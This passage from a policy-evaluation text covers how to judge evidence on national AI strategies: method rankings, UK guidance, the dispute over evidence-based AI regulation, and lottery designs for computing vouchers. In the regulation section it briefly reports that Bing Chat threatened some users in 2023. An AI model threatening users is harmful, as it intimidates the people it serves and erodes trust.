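Contribution analysis is useful when several causes jointly produce an outcome, but the word "contributed" can cover effects of very different sizes. A policy contributed to a product launch if it moved the launch forward by a week, and also if the company would have gone bankrupt without it. A ministry that reports a contribution should therefore say what would probably have been different without the policy, even if it can't quantify the difference.

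### Checking a statistical estimate

Process tracing can also show whether a statistical estimate makes sense. Suppose researchers use a synthetic control and estimate that France had six more generative-AI developers at the end of 2023 than it would have had without its generative-AI policy. The state committed no grants until June 2024, so the grants themselves cannot explain the gap. The researchers would need to find evidence that the announcement or the coordinator had an effect, or accept that the synthetic France was a poor match.

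Researchers can also combine comparisons between cases with evidence from within each case in a single statistical model. In *Mixing Methods*, Humphreys and Jacobs (2015) built a Bayesian model that does this and applied it to the origins of electoral systems and the causes of civil war.

Their later online chapter, *Mixing methods*, shows how much this depends on the comparison, using an example in which a treatment affects the outcome only through one intermediate step. When the researcher knows that the treatment was random, the estimated probability that the treatment caused the outcome, in a case that had both, is 81%. Finding that the intermediate step happened raises this only to 83%, while finding that it did not happen lowers it to 53%. When the researcher does not know that the treatment was random, they learn almost nothing from checking the step.

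Governments rarely choose whom to help at random. A strong company may use public computing time exactly as the policy intended, even if it would have grown just as much with rented machines. Evidence that the steps occurred therefore cannot replace a good comparison.

Combining process tracing with a statistical estimate is most promising for single programmes. If an evaluator of Canada's AI Compute Access Fund found that companies just above the funding cutoff grew faster than those just below it, the evaluator would next check invoices and usage records. The estimate would be more credible if the funded companies had bought more computing power than the unfunded ones before they began to grow faster. If both groups had bought the same amount, the fund probably did not work by giving companies more computing power, and the evaluator would need to look for another explanation, such as the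 award's effect on investors.

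## What evidence claims about AI policy should meet

A government can prove from its accounts that it spent €289 million, but to prove that its strategy made the country a leader in AI, it needs to know how the country and its rivals would have done without the strategy. Researchers in health and economic policy have long had standards for judging claims about a policy's effects, but they wrote most of them for programmes with many recipients, so the standards fit a grant scheme better than a national strategy.

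### Ranking studies by method

Reviewers often score studies by how well their methods rule out other explanations. The levels below come from *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)*, the scoring system of What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy. The examples are illustrative.

| Level | What researchers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare treated with untreated groups, or before with after, without adjusting for other differences | The rise in firms' AI use after Canada published a strategy |
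| 2 | Make the same comparison with adequate control variables | A comparison of AI use with and without a strategy, controlling for income |
| 3 | Compare the change in a treated group with the change in a similar untreated group | The 42-country study of inventors |
| 4 | Use a rule or event that assigns the policy almost at random | Howell's comparison of firms just above and below a grant cutoff |
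| 5 | Assign the policy at random | The Communities That Care trial |

The centre shortlists only studies that could score at least 3. The official evaluations of the Canadian and French strategies would not qualify as evidence of effects because they had no comparison group for outcomes.

A study can also lose points if researchers carry out a good method badly. Under What Works Growth's *Quick-scoring guide for the Maryland Scientific Method Scale*, a randomised trial drops from 5 to 4 if it has one severe problem, such as many participants dropping out, and to 3 if it has two or more. A study that uses an instrument can score 4 only if the instrument affects the outcome through the policy alone. Otherwise reviewers score the study on its underlying method. The study of public research money in European regions could lose its 4 because defence budgets may lead directly to AI patents.

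What Works Growth's *Guide to scoring evidence using the Maryland Scientific Method Scale* (2016) lists two common methods, "additionality" and impact modelling, as impossible to score. Additionality studies usually start with a programme's total results and subtract what would have happened anyway, often using recipients' own estimates. The answers that ISED collected from funded firms and researchers are estimates of this kind.

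Health researchers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates a whole body of evidence instead of single studies. Randomised trials start at "high" certainty and other studies usually start at "low". Reviewers lower the rating if the evidence is biased, imprecise, inconsistent, only indirectly relevant, or likely to be missing unpublished results. They can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large. Howell's study scores well on the Maryland scale, but GRADE reviewers would lower its rating as evidence about Canada's AI Compute Access Fund, because it concerns cash grants to American energy firms between 1995 and 2013.

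### Where rankings help and where they mislead

Both systems rightly give most weight to the comparison. Suppose business use of AI in Canada rose from 12% to 60% but would have reached 45% anyway. A before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect by 33 points, even if it surveyed a million firms. Even a small randomised trial of a single programme would, on average, estimate that programme's effect correctly.

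Rankings work less well for a one-off national policy. Nobody assigns strategies to countries at random, so studies of whole strategies will rarely score above 3, and studies of very different quality can score 3. The 42-country study and many studies of China's pilot zones could all do so, despite doubts about their comparison groups. Scoring each study separately also would not show that the zone studies rely on the same 18 approvals.

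The Maryland scale also gives studies without a comparison group a score of at most 2, although such evidence can sometimes refute a claim even when it is much too weak to prove one. For example, the dates of France's generative-AI grants are enough to show that the money did not pay for the creation of the first wave of companies.

A high score does not make a study relevant either. A randomised trial of computing vouchers could score 5 without showing whether publishing a strategy attracts investors. What Works Growth's *Distinguishing between good and bad impact evaluations* states that ranking is "not an exact science" and often requires judgement. Reviewers also have many scales to choose from. OECD's *Mobilising Evidence for Good Governance* lists at least 20 sets of evidence standards.

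### The UK's guidance

The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its central guide to evaluating policy, sets a more flexible standard, with no fixed criteria for a good evaluation. Officials choose methods to suit the question, intended use, budget and data, and usually combine several.

The guide's advice on regional programmes applies well to national strategies. Governments choose places for investment because of their strengths or weaknesses, so evaluators may not find similar places to compare them with. In that case, the UK Government recommends a synthetic control or, if no credible counterfactual exists, methods that test each causal step. It also suggests evaluating complementary projects together, because each one confounds estimates of the others.

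Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) advises evaluators to consider experiments first and rule them out only when they are not feasible or appropriate. It also advises them to be open to methods such as difference-in-differences, and to consider tracing the causal steps when an intervention is part of a complex system. The UK's Evaluation Task Force published the guidance as an annex to the Magenta Book, according to the Government Analysis Function's *New guidance on evaluating the impact of AI interventions*.

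The guidance covers AI tools that public bodies use, such as a chatbot on a government website, and not national strategies. But its main reason for preferring experiments is that officials can control who gets access to a digital tool, and when. They have the same control over computing time, software vouchers and online courses, but they can't control who is affected by the announcement of a plan.

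### The dispute over evidence in AI policy

Many politicians and researchers want AI policy to rest on evidence, but critics worry that this demand can delay regulation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give several examples of this demand in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced AI models in 2024. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

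Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased. Researchers know most about harms that are easy to measure, that have happened before, and that companies choose to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023.

They also point out that industries have used doubt to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence", although the Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. This example shows that people can demand evidence in bad faith, but not that governments should act on weak evidence.

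Their stronger argument distinguishes *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models or report incidents. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information.

Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including independent risk assessments and whistleblower protection. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025, while Canada and the UK had each adopted only one, a government AI institute. They expect most of the measures to impose little burden, partly because leading developers had already promised some of them, but they do not estimate the cost.

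The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors accept that industries have used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and they have since urged governments to speed up the production of evidence. They want developers to test models before release and publish more about safety, and outside researchers to have legal protection. They also favour "if-then" rules, in which policymakers agree in advance how they will respond to particular findings. The main remaining disagreement is how far to restrict AI while the evidence is still weak.

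Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may adopt measures that do not work and are hard to remove, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The evidence is already strong for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, but for risks from future capabilities it comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A UN panel similarly warns that it may be too late to act by the time evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

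These warnings mostly concern evidence about risks, which differs from evidence about remedies. A government can know that AI-enabled fraud is common without knowing whether its new law reduces fraud.

Process rules such as mandatory reporting can make a successful law look like a failure. Suppose 250 serious AI incidents happen each year and companies report 20% of them, or 50. A new law reduces the number of incidents to 200 but also raises the reporting rate to 80%, so companies report 160. Reported incidents more than triple even though actual incidents fall by a fifth. To avoid this problem, a government could require reporting a year or two before its other rules begin.

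### Adopting a policy before anyone can prove it works

Governments need less evidence to try a policy than to say that it worked. GRADE allows for this difference by having panels rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of their recommendation. A panel can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if, for example, patients would otherwise die and the treatment is probably safe.

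A simple rule for adopting a policy is

p × B > C

where p is the chance that the policy works, B is the benefit if it does, and C is the cost. Suppose a voucher scheme costs C$100 million and has a 30% chance of producing benefits worth C$500 million. A C$10 million trial would reveal whether it works, and the government would then run the scheme only if it does.

| Choice | Expected net benefit (C$ million) |
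|---|---|
| Adopt now | 0.3 × 500 − 100 = 50 |
| Run the trial first, with no loss from delay | 0.3 × (500 − 100) − 10 = 110 |
| Run the trial first, but delay halves the benefit | 0.3 × (250 − 100) − 10 = 35 |

Adopting the scheme now is reasonable even though it will probably fail, but without an evaluation the government could not honestly claim later that it had worked. The trial is the better choice unless the delay destroys more than 40% of the benefit. This trade-off illustrates the evidence dilemma. A real trial would give less certain results and so be worth less, but many trials need not cause delay, because officials can run them while handing out the first vouchers.

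The evidence required should also depend on the consequences of being wrong. A government can end a one-year voucher scheme easily, but companies may spend years adapting to a law, so it makes sense to demand more evidence for the law. Proof of an effect is not always enough to justify a policy. If evaluators proved that a subsidy raised firms' use of AI by 1 percentage point, a government could still reject it as too expensive.

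### The minimum evidence for five claims

Once a government starts to claim results, the evidence it needs depends on the claim:

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| The government spent the money | Audited payments, with dates and recipients | Budget announcements |
| Recipients changed their behaviour | Records from before and after, covering nearly all recipients | A survey of those who chose to reply |
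| A programme had an effect on recipients | Similar applicants who missed out for reasons unrelated to their prospects, in large enough numbers | Recipients' opinions, or growth among winners |
| The strategy had a national effect | A credible counterfactual for the country, placebo tests, and evidence on the steps in between | A national rise, or the sum of programme effects |
| The strategy made the country lead | A national effect larger than the country's lead over its closest rival | A higher place in a ranking |

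A well-written plan is not evidence for any of these claims. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, developed a method for scoring the policies of seven countries and the EU on criteria such as coverage and readiness for implementation. They state that the scores do not estimate outcomes.

The second claim is about change, not cause, so the government can make it without knowing how many recipients would have changed anyway.

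A claim about a national effect needs several kinds of evidence, because comparisons between countries, studies of single programmes and process tracing each have different weaknesses. Evaluators can also check whether the results are consistent. Suppose a synthetic control suggests that a strategy raised the share of firms using AI by 6 percentage points, but its programmes reached only 2% of firms. Direct help could explain at most 2 of the 6 points, so the government would need evidence that the rest came from other effects of the strategy, such as firms copying the ones that got help.

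A claim that the strategy made the country lead needs the most evidence. Suppose a country is 2 points ahead of its closest rival, and evaluators estimate that the strategy added 3 points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 5. The interval includes effects smaller than the 2-point lead, so the country might have led without the strategy. If the strategy also drew researchers away from the rival, evaluators would have to estimate that effect too. The French government made this kind of claim when it said its strategy had made France an AI champion, but the Cour des comptes had no counterfactual for France or its rivals.

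### Designing a strategy so that evaluators can test it

Small changes to a programme before launch can determine whether anyone can evaluate it later. The UK Government's examples are random allocation, the order of a roll-out and access to administrative data. Pelissari and colleagues note that most national AI strategies don't even include a way to track progress. Argentina's 2019 plan is an exception, with more than 70 indicators, but indicators do not replace a comparison group. If evaluators tested 70 indicators of a strategy that had no effect, they would expect three or four to be significant at the 5% level by chance.

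Governments could build comparison groups into several common parts of an AI strategy:

| Design | Possible use | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Computing time with too many applicants | Applicants who lost the draw |
| Published scoring cutoff | Grants or research chairs | Applicants just below the cutoff |
| Phased roll-out in random order | Local AI advice centres | Areas still waiting |
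| Random encouragement | Free online courses open to everyone | People who got no invitation |

When awards depend on a scoring cutoff, officials should score every application before anyone sets the number of awards, because an official could otherwise move the cutoff to help a favoured firm. They should also keep the scores of applicants who missed out.

A phased roll-out needs many areas to detect smaller effects. If a government randomly chose four of nine regional centres to open first, it could usually detect only effects of at least about 1.9 times the standard deviation of the outcome between regions. With 100 centres, half of them opening first, the smallest effect it could usually detect falls to about 0.6 standard deviations. The comparison also ends when the last centres open, so the government cannot use it to measure long-run effects.

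Random encouragement suits programmes that the government does not want to withhold from anyone, such as the free AI courses in Canada's strategy. Suppose 30% of students randomly chosen for a personal invitation take a course, compared with 10% of the others, and 12% of the invited group later find AI-related jobs, compared with 11% of the others. The invitation raised the share taking the course by 20 points and the share finding such jobs by 1 point. If it affected jobs only through the course, the course raised the chance of such a job by 1/0.20 = 5 points for the students it persuaded. Evaluators would need large groups to detect the 1-point difference, which is about five standard errors with 50,000 students in each group but only about 1.6 with 5,000.

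Data from before the launch make every design more precise. If a firm's spending on AI before the programme correlates at 0.7 with its spending afterwards, adjusting for the earlier figure roughly halves the variance of the estimate, as doubling the sample would. Officials have to collect these data before the money arrives. Frontier Economics also advises them to document exactly what "business as usual" is, so that readers know what the programme is compared with.

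*Preregistration* means publishing the evaluation plan before collecting or analysing outcome data. According to the UK Government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026), departments should now be transparent by default and preregister in proportion to the size of the evaluation. Registering evaluations on a central registry has been compulsory since April 2024, though an entry needs only minimal detail. A full plan also specifies the outcomes, analysis and sample size. Evaluators can change it later if they explain why. If Chinese officials had named one main outcome for the pilot zones in 2019, readers could distinguish it from the many other outcomes researchers tried.

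Governments should also record every applicant's score, business number, award and payment dates. French officials struggled to reconstruct what the first phase of their strategy had cost, and such a record would have given them much of that information. Firms that missed out may not want their records made public, but a government could publish the awards and give approved researchers secure access to the rest.

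### A lottery for computing vouchers

Suppose 1,000 eligible small firms apply for 400 computing vouchers worth C$50,000 each, and the government draws the winners at random. The main outcome is whether, two years later, a firm uses an AI system that it built or adapted. Without vouchers, 30% of the firms would do so.

The standard error of the difference between winners and losers is

√(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/400 + 1/600)) = 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points

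The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors, or about 8.3 percentage points, so the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to about 38%.

Not every winner will use the voucher. If 70% do, and the vouchers have no effect on the rest, an 8.3-point difference between winners and losers means an effect of 8.3/0.7, or about 11.8 points, on firms that used one. The same calculation for other sizes, always with vouchers for 40% of applicants, gives:

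| Applicants | Vouchers | Detectable effect of winning (points) | Detectable effect of using a voucher (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 26 | 37 |
| 250 | 100 | 17 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 8 | 12 |
| 4,000 | 1,600 | 4 | 6 |

A lottery with 100 applicants could detect only enormous effects. Officials running a small scheme could combine several rounds of applications if the rules stay the same.

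Missing data would do more harm than a small sample. If a fifth of firms in each group did not reply, the smallest detectable effect of winning would rise only from 8.3 to 9.3 points. But if the losers who replied were mostly the successful ones, the estimate would be too low however many firms took part. Using tax records, or a short questionnaire that every applicant agrees to complete, would reduce this risk.

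The result would also help the government judge whether the vouchers are worth the money. If the effect is 8.3 points, spending C$20 million would lead about 33 more firms to use AI, at a cost of roughly C$600,000 each. In a country with a million businesses, 33 firms would raise the national share by about 0.003 percentage points. So a lottery could show that the vouchers worked, but they still wouldn't plausibly explain a national rise of several points.

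### Cost, fairness and politics

Evaluation usually costs little compared with the programme. If each survey cost C$500, surveying all 1,000 firms would cost 2.5% of the voucher budget. That is worth paying to learn whether to spend another C$20 million, but not for a scheme with 100 applicants, where the evaluation could detect only effects of 26 points or more.

When 1,000 eligible firms apply for 400 vouchers, 600 will miss out however officials choose, and a lottery at least gives every applicant the same chance. Some people may still think a lottery unfair because it ignores merit. Their objection is stronger if officials can tell which firms would benefit most, because a lottery would then waste some of the money.

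A partial lottery is a reasonable compromise. Officials could fund the best 200 applicants, reject the weakest 300, and draw 200 winners from the 500 in the middle. The smallest detectable effect would rise from 8.3 to 11.7 points, and the result would apply only to the middle group, which is often the group that matters most for deciding whether to expand a scheme. Frontier Economics encourages evaluators to consult an ethics committee before they withhold a programme from anyone.

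Applicants who lose may apply again and win, which would make the estimate less precise. If a fifth of the losers won vouchers the next year and used them at the same rate, the gap in voucher use between the groups would fall from 70 to 56 points. The smallest effect of using a voucher that the study could detect would rise from 11.8 to 14.8 points. Making losers wait two years to reapply would prevent this, but it would deny them a chance at a voucher in the meantime for the sake of the evaluation.

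If officials object that AI changes too fast for a fixed trial, they could keep the voucher rules fixed within each round and change them between rounds, with a separate lottery each time. The UK Government recommends testing and adjusting the uncertain parts of a programme at small scale, but says this does not replace a proper evaluation of the final version.

The political objections are harder to answer. Ministers like to choose and announce winners, and a trial may show that a popular scheme does nothing. Preregistration makes a bad result harder to hide, which benefits the public but gives ministers a reason to avoid preregistering.

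An if-then rule could reduce the temptation to explain away a disappointing result. Before the draw, the government might promise to end the scheme if the confidence interval rules out an effect of 5 points or more. This works only if the trial is large enough. If the vouchers had no effect, the rule would end the scheme only about 40% of the time with 1,000 applicants, but more than 90% of the time with 4,000.
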